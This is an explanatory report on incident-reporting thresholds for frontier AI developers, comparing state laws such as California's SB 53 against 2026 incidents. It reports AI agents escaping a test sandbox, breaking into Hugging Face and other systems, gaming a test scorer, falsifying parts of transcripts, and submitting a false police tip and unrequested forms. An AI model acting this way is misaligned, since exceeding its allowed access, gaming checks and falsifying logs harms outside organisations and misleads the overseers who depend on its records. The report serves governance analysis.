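# Incident reporting thresholds for frontier AI developers

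## What a reporting threshold decides

A reporting threshold is the test an event must meet before a company has to report it to an authority. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have worked under such tests for decades. Lawmakers are now writing them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws usually define these companies by how much computation they use to train a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the cutoff as 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California, which adds a revenue test of $500 million a year.

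The reporting rules are new. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) counted four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since approved their own laws, and in October 2026 three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance.

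Every incident reporting scheme has to define which events companies must report, and there are four basic types of threshold. Under a harm threshold, a company must report an event only if it caused death, injury, damage or another harm listed in the law. Under a severity threshold, whether or how quickly a company must report an event depends on how serious it was or could have been. Under a pattern threshold, a company must report minor events only after enough similar ones have occurred. Under a near-miss threshold, a company must report even a single event that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard, a person or luck prevented it. A law can combine several of these thresholds.

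### What the reports are for

Wei and Heim divide the purposes of reporting systems into safety learning and accountability. Safety learning means that developers and others change their products and procedures after an incident to prevent a recurrence. Accountability means that an authority can order a correction or impose a penalty, and that the prospect of this deters carelessness. There is some evidence of deterrence. In a 2023 study by Kesari that they cite, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms dropped unsafe practices.

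Learning and accountability conflict as purposes of incident reporting. A company that expects to be fined for what it reports has little reason to volunteer anything. Wei and Heim found that systems built for both purposes are rare. A government that wants both may need separate systems.

Another purpose of reporting is to warn others, which depends on speed. A report can alert an authority that has to respond, another developer whose model has the same fault, or the company affected by the incident. Someone whose systems are still exposed needs a brief notice the same day, whereas an investigator studying causes can wait two months for a full account. In a longer version under the same title, Wei and Heim (2025) list early warning among the uses of incident data, though they set emergency response aside because it calls for a very different design.

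### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim describe four stages on the way to harm. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm, such as a dangerous skill that testers discover in a model. A "situation" arises when the developer exposes that hazard to a setting where harm could follow, for instance by releasing the model to the public. The third stage is a near miss, as when a model makes a political deepfake for a user but social media platforms remove it before it spreads. The last stage is a harm event, as when attackers use a cyberweapon that an AI system generated.

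Wei and Heim use "issues" for hazards and situations, which are conditions, and reserve "incidents" for near misses and harm events, which happen at a particular time. People find issues by looking for them, through model evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). They can discover an incident only after the system has interacted with its surroundings and something has gone wrong, or nearly so. Incidents can happen before release, since a model can also cause harm during training or testing.

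The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes any "near harm event". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference through the field's main definitions and lists the border between a near miss and a realised incident as an unsolved problem.

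Under a harm threshold, developers must report harm events but not near misses. A near-miss threshold covers both, but still excludes hazards and situations. Severity and pattern thresholds have no fixed place on the chain. Severity measures how bad an event was or could have been, not how close it came to causing harm. An agent stopped before it entered a hospital's network may deserve more attention than one that deleted someone's holiday photos. A pattern threshold depends on the number of events.

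The point on the chain at which reporting begins is one of seven design choices in Wei and Heim's framework, under the name "level of risk materialization". The other six are:

- the policy goal, learning or accountability;
- the actors who submit reports and those who receive them;
- the type of incident, which may concern safety, rights or security;
- enforcement, voluntary or mandatory;
- the reporter's anonymity, with open, confidential and anonymous as the options;
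- the action that follows a report: sharing it with trusted parties, disclosing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

Proposals for AI tend to omit some of these choices. When Wei and Heim coded 30 articles on AI incident reporting against the framework, only three addressed all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, and 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory. The choices are also linked. Wei and Heim found that in the established industries, mandates generally apply to severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. A law requiring developers to report every near miss would therefore be stricter than the usual practice in those industries.

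### One event under four rules

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools. Without being told to, the agent tries to enter the computer system of a company that has no part in the test. A safeguard blocks the attempt. Nobody loses anything, and the company never notices.

The story could also have gone three other ways. In one version, the agent gets in, changes nothing and leaves. In another, the safeguard holds, but the same kind of attempt happens three times in a month. In the worst version, the agent gets in and deletes order records, and the company loses a week's trade. The table is based on an assumed pattern threshold of three similar events within 90 days.

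| What happens | Harm threshold | Severity threshold | Pattern threshold | Near-miss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blocked attempt | No report | Report only if potential harm counts and the target was important enough | No report; the count stands at one | Report |
| Entry without damage | No report, unless entry itself is a listed harm | Report more likely | No report; the count stands at one | Report |
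| Three blocked attempts | No report | Same as for one attempt, if the rule weighs each event alone | Report after the third | A report each time |
| Entry with loss | Report, if the loss is of a listed kind and size | Report, perhaps on a shorter deadline | No report under this rule alone | Report, if the rule also covers actual harm |

The bottom row shows that a pattern threshold makes sense only alongside another rule, because it would let a single costly event go unreported. The row also shows that a harm threshold doesn't cover all harm, since "a listed kind and size" can be a very high bar. The American state bills in CSIS's comparison define catastrophic risk by figures such as 50 or 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and a week of lost orders falls far below those figures.

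Entry without damage is the hardest case to classify, because the outside company might well call the intrusion itself a harm. The federal guidance of October 2026 avoids that argument by using loss of control as its test. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance's central term is the control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed action that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under these definitions, the successful entry is an incident even if it caused no damage, and the blocked attempt is at least a candidate for a near miss. If an outsider had tricked the agent into the attempt, the action would count as instructed under the guidance, and the event would fit neither category.

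The three blocked attempts could count as three incidents or as one incident that lasted a month. Sidhu and colleagues leave this open, and raise the same question about a single failure that recurs across many separate deployments of a model. The answer changes the amount of paperwork under a near-miss threshold, but under a pattern threshold it can determine whether there is a report at all, because a developer that treats the whole month as one event never reaches the three needed for a pattern.

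Gaps in wording matter because companies use them. Kesari also studied state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. According to Wei and Heim, companies did not report such breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key too, and consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed the gap.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, explains that security reporting normally assumes an attacker who exploits a weakness and an operator who is harmed. Safety reporting is meant to protect outsiders from the AI system. In the example, the outside company would therefore see the same few minutes of activity as a security incident, and the developer would see them as a safety incident. But if the safeguard holds, the developer may be the only party that knows anything happened, and so the only one that can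 report it.

### Recording, reporting and publishing

A law can require a developer to record an event, report it to an authority or disclose it to the public, and can impose any of these duties without the others. The developer in the example might only log the blocked attempt. It might report the attempt in confidence to a state office, which later publishes an annual count without names. Or it might publish an account on its own website even though no law requires it to tell anyone.

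Recording comes first because the later steps depend on it. Nobody can apply a pattern threshold to a third attempt if the developer did not record the first two, so the threshold for logging an event has to be lower than the threshold for reporting it to the authority. CSIS found that developers must generally keep compliance documents for the life of a model plus five years, or for ten years under the EU AI Act, but a compliance file need not contain every blocked connection. Sidhu and colleagues argue that useful records preserve both technical context (what the agent did and what permissions it had) and organisational context (who approved the arrangement and what safeguards were supposed to be in place). Automated logging alone will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3%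 of incidents.

Wei and Heim distinguish reporting, sharing and disclosure by who gives information to whom, though writers on AI policy often use the terms interchangeably. Reporting goes one way, from one party to a single recipient with oversight. Sharing happens among many parties on an equal footing, such as developers. Disclosure goes from one party to many, including the public or the people an incident has affected.

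The federal guidance is similar. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises it as advising organisations to meet existing legal reporting duties, voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with two federal centres, and tell the public as early as feasible "where appropriate". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses governance arrangements, also has separate criteria for an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for sharing or public notice, and published official records of specific incidents, so a jurisdiction could meet the first two without telling the public anything.

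### The reporting clock

The reporting clock sets how long a company has to file and when that time starts. The starting moment can matter more than the time allowed, though it gets less attention. In the laws CSIS compared, the time allowed ranges from 24 hours, for an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to 15 days.

In the blocked-attempt example, the agent might act on 2 March, the date of occurrence. An engineer reading old logs notices the attempt on 20 March, the date of discovery, and the developer files on 27 March, the date of report. If a 15-day clock runs from discovery, the deadline is 4 April and the developer is early. If the clock ran from occurrence, the deadline would have been 17 March, three days before anyone at the company knew about the attempt.

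There is good reason to start the reporting deadline at discovery, but this gives a developer that checks its logs once a quarter more time than one that checks daily. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, mentions a 2026 event that Anthropic did not detect for 72 days and another about which OpenAI notified Australia after 84 days. If a report gives only its filing date, readers cannot tell whether the delay came from detecting the incident or from reporting it.

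Some thresholds add another date, the day the duty to report begins. Under a harm threshold, the agent might enter the outside company's system in March, but the duty would not begin until the loss came to light in June. Under a pattern threshold, the duty begins with the third event, or perhaps on the day someone recognises that the three are connected. Even more basic dates can be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template asks for start, end and detection dates without formally defining them, so "end" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

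Phased reporting eases the conflict between speed and accuracy. The developer files a short notice soon after discovery and adds causes and findings later. Wei and Heim think this could suit high-severity AI incidents, because an authority can decide whether to respond while the developer is still investigating.

### Three yardsticks

The thresholds can be compared on three criteria. The first is information gained, meaning what people outside the company learn from a report and whether they can use it. More reports do not necessarily provide more information. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold can be so low that reports of doubtful value flood the system.

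Second, a reporting threshold affects which secrets a developer has to reveal. A report on the blocked attempt might reveal that an unreleased model exists, how the developer tests it, or which safeguard came close to failing. Some of that is commercially sensitive, and some would help an attacker. The risk depends heavily on who receives the report. Facts that are fairly safe to share with one government office can be damaging if they appear on a public website.

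The third is trust gained or lost. This includes the public's trust in developers and authorities, and developers' trust that an authority will handle their reports fairly. The blocked attempt could raise public trust if readers take it as proof that the safeguard works, or lower it if they focus on the fact that the agent tried.

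## Five incidents of 2026 and how they became known

Five incidents from 2026 can be used to test the four thresholds. In each, AI agents acted on an outside organisation's computer systems in ways that the company running the agents had not intended. The results ranged from a break-in at a company's production servers to a web form that was marked as spam. Where the dates are known, the developers took between nine days and almost twelve weeks to tell the affected organisations.

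### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

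In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dated the break-in to 11–13 July and listed the damage. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

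Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the intrusion. The company had detected the break-in itself earlier that week, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that autonomous agents were responsible, but not whose they were or which model powered them.

OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models four days later. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems set off an investigation, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its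 models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

In that first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the fuller account in the August report, the team's alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came three days after Hugging Face's notice, and at first nobody connected the two. Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the intrusion, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents.

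OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They fixed the flaws they knew about and told the software's vendor on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in began. OpenAI says the people leading that response did not know about the agents' messages or did not grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these lapses, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

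These dates complicate any reporting deadline counted from discovery. OpenAI knew about agents misbehaving in its own systems by 27 June, about a serious internal compromise by 5 July, and about the harm to Hugging Face only on 20 July. The starting date depends on whether the reportable event is the agents' behaviour or the damage to someone else.

OpenAI corrected its account as the investigation went on. In its earlier July statement, it had called one of the models "pre-release". On 28 July it described the model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, and added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists later edits to the public accounts of the incident and argues that they are not evidence of failed reporting, because a dated correction preserves what a company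 knew at each point. That seems right, and it is a practical argument for phased reports.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two staff members from METR, which is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They worked from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

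They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attack's main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's July statement had described it as an attempt to get test solutions. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as set, and their reasoning shows them looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. The agents were also wrong about the scorer, which did not run the check they were trying to get around. According to OpenAI, the break-in did not improve their scores.

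METR's findings are the best outside evidence on the case, but they cover only part of it. OpenAI limited the review period to 26 June to 13 July. The review did not cover the events of May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's response, so it can't show whether OpenAI should have caught the problem sooner. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

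The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Any reporting rule that relies on automatic logs could face the same problem.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledged that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It nonetheless stands by its conclusions.

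### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and its statistics portal publishes figures on billing and medicine use. In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

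OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in an email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

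The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Services Australia did not notice. OpenAI found the access in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. The delay is usually given as 84 days, counted from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. It is 83 days if both dates are taken from the same country's calendar.

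Nobody read OpenAI's email for a day and a half. OpenAI had sent it to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they found it at 2.12 pm on 11 September. They began testing whether the weakness was real on 14 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent its email. Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). A law that requires notice "to the government" would have to specify which office, because the first office to hear of this breach was not one that could respond to it.

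### Three organisations breached during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package in a public code library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

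*When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a blog post by Onyx Digital Intelligence, also puts the number of Anthropic models at three. This is weak corroboration because the post's author acknowledges drafting it with Claude. At least 91 days passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure, and up to 120 if the first test took place at the start of April.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

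On 9 October Anthropic published a report on incidents that it judged less severe than some earlier ones and that it wrote had "minimal real-world impact". According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the company sorted them into four types, including submitting forms the model should not have submitted and bypassing restrictions on access to public data.

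Two of the cases involved government forms. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* cites a department spokesman, who said the department did not process the applications because all 20 were incomplete.

The other case concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a police website with a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reported that the police later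 found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that the site had never forwarded it to them.

The model's instructions matter for classifying this event. According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in to accounts, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything with destructive consequences, but had not expressly told it not to submit forms. The false tip was therefore unintended, but whether the model broke a rule depends on how broadly one reads "destructive".

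Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and then stopped the automated testing. It notified the police on 7 October. On 9 October, the day it published its report, it contacted the Super Intelligence Force, the new White House unit that oversees AI. The report did not name the outside organisations because, the company said, some of them had asked it not to. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a press release.

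### The attempts on Epoch AI's website

The fifth incident occurred while Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation, was testing a model for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. The company's agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, attempted exploits against the site and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events, all in October 2026, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Both organisations reported the events voluntarily.

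This is the closest real counterpart to the blocked attempt in the earlier example, but there were three attempts, and an outside evaluator was running the agents. Under a law that places duties only on developers, reporting would depend on the evaluator passing on the information.

### Dates and delays

The table gives Australian dates for the Medicare case. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Victim or authority told | Published | Discovered by |
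|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Victim |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Developer |
| Three organisations | From April | By 30 July | — | 30 July | Unconfirmed; the developer announced it |
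| Visa applications | — | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October | Developer |
| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Developer |
| Epoch AI website | October | — | — | Late 2026 | Unconfirmed; both parties reported it |

In three of the cases, the dates are firm enough to show separately how long the developer took to find the event and how long it then took to tell anyone.

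| Incident | Days until the developer knew | Days from then until it told the victim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 | At least 29 | 83 |
| Police tip | 72 | 9 | 81 |

The last two totals are nearly the same, but the causes differ. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the police tip and then told the police within nine days, so a 15-day deadline running from discovery would not have made that report any earlier. In the Medicare case, the same deadline would have made the email at least two weeks earlier. To shorten the rest of the delay, a rule would have to require developers to look for incidents, for example by reviewing their logs at fixed intervals.

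Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed an incident of its own much faster. According to its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quoted on 5 August, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. No more than 11 days passed between the first of these actions and publication. The agents' attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, the software platform the agents had accessed, and worked with it to inform the users the agents had interacted with. The comparison with OpenAI is only partly fair, because the institute was watching one short evaluation while OpenAI had billions of past runs to search, but the case does show that prompt disclosure is possible when somebody notices an incident quickly.

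### Who noticed

Only one of the five incidents, the attack on Hugging Face, is known to have come to light through its victim. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to notice because it is a technology company with automated monitoring and staff who could analyse the attack within hours. Services Australia did not notice an intruder in its portal. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for almost three months, but a single anonymous message marked as spam gave them no reason to suspect an AI developer. The public would probably never have heard of either of these last two incidents if the developer had not gone looking.

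The developers seem to have searched for other incidents partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. By 28 July, OpenAI was reviewing its models' wider activity as well as the break-in, and it reported finding a small number of other cases in which models had used exposed credentials. Its security team documented the Medicare access within the next two weeks. The two reviews were probably connected, and if so, Hugging Face's public notice helped reveal the Medicare access.

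Outsiders found other events before any developer had disclosed them. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 September, used evidence from a web security service to identify three attempts to hack public data providers. One targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June, shortly after the Medicare access. The paper linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents already attributed to OpenAI, and traced agent activity back to at least 6 March. Most of the researchers work at or with Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour.

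A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reported additional attempts, which failed, on the US Department of Education and on Library and Archives Canada. It found no sign that the agents had reached any non-public information. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* dates the attempt on the Department of Education to 17 June. The department heard of it on 25 September, 100 days later. Some evidence pointed to OpenAI's models, but nobody had confirmed that.

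### How many incidents there were

No reliable total exists for 2026 because the organisations that publish figures count different things. Anthropic counted three organisations in its July disclosure. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 evaluation attempts. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident, as five if each outside service whose accounts or systems the agents used is counted separately, or as hundreds if each agent is.

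Some cases became public only because a testing firm checked its own work. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm invented a company name for an evaluation and later discovered that a real web domain had the same name. In a handful of runs, models tried to get into the real domain.

Outside tallies are estimates and can be too high or too low. Cable and colleagues estimate that about 30,000 scans on the security service from November 2025 to September 2026 may have come from agents. Some of those may be ordinary automated traffic, and many more may belong to a single task. But researchers can find only activity that leaves traces on public services, and they can't always tell who was behind it. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a 14 October entry on suspected agents searching historical newspapers. Both the model and its operator remain unknown.

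## State laws that wait for harm

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". Their shared definition of that term depends mostly on harm that has already happened, so whether state law required reports of the five incidents depends largely on the harm they caused. None is known to have killed or injured anyone, and nothing published about them suggests damage close to a billion dollars.

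California's law came first. State senator Scott Wiener had written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

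### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four events that a frontier developer must report:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
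- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

Every type of incident on SB 53's reporting list except deception requires actual harm. If a foreign government copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt as a result. The law's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition that also covers weight theft that damages property. This affects which employees the law protects but doesn't change what the developer has to report.

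The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
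- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that was already public in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a combination of software to which the model made no material contribution. It also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

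These definitions set very different thresholds for injury and for financial loss. A single injury triggers a report if loss of control caused it, but an agent that did $900 million of damage to a payment network and hurt nobody would not trigger one. Ten separate attacks costing $200 million each would not trigger one either, unless the authorities treated them as a single incident.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

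A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

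If a developer learns that such an incident has put someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition. If an agent gets into a hospital's network and could shut down equipment at any moment, there is no critical safety incident yet unless the agent has deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Without that deception, SB 53 requires no warning, though other laws might.

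SB 53 also does not require anyone to tell the victim. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymous, combined information.

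The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under this part of the law.

### New York's two versions, and Illinois

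New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a much wider threshold. The text that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covered events that might have harmed nobody: a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use of a model. Developers had to report these events if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. This was closer to a severity threshold, because potential harm counted.

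Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed changes, which New York finalised in an amending bill in 2026. Gluck found in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the amended law defines a critical safety incident exactly as California's does. The remaining differences are mostly procedural. A developer must report an incident to New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, and the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. The department can also write rules to implement the act.

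The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This is stricter than California's wording, because a developer can't postpone the deadline by delaying that determination. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the five incidents.

The June text might have required a report before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had treated the compromise of its internal software service on 5 July as a critical failure of controls and as evidence of increased risk, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack began. But the people responding did not yet understand the agents' role, so OpenAI might still not have reported in time.

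Illinois followed with SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that SB 315's definition of a critical safety incident is also identical to California's. The bill's main novelty is a requirement for outside safety auditors, which Illinois was the first state to impose, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor might notice events that fall below the reporting threshold, but the requirement does not change the definition of a reportable incident.

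### California's finding on Hugging Face

Arnold and Llerena compared the break-in with the definition in July, soon after OpenAI acknowledged it. The clauses that require harm clearly did not apply, so only the deception condition could. They thought this condition was arguably met, since the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete their test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve a task, and it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

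The exception for evaluations probably did not apply either. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception in question, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skills. The statute has no general exclusion for safety tests, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception as if it covered any test of this kind. If an agent injured someone after a loss of control during a test, the developer would have to report the incident.

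Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, which is far less severe than the disasters the law describes.

State officials reached the same conclusion. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow's testimony is the clearest official reading of the law so far, though it is not a formal ruling.

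It also came 16 days before METR reported that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which is much better evidence of deception than the public had in July. The break-in was also closer to meeting the condition about catastrophic risk than it first appeared. The law's definition names autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the break-in involved both, but it had no clear connection to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Snow's reading still seems more likely, but the later evidence makes it less certain.

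California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in and related incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the grounds as public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and mentions no claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53.

### Proposals to change the law

Wiener's view of his own law, SB 53, seems to have shifted, or at least his emphasis has. In July he told KQED that he still considered it strong, though he didn't think the work was finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it had "multiple state pathways" for triggering its provisions. Nobody can test this now, but the state could have learned about the problem through SB 1047's audits, without relying on incident reports.

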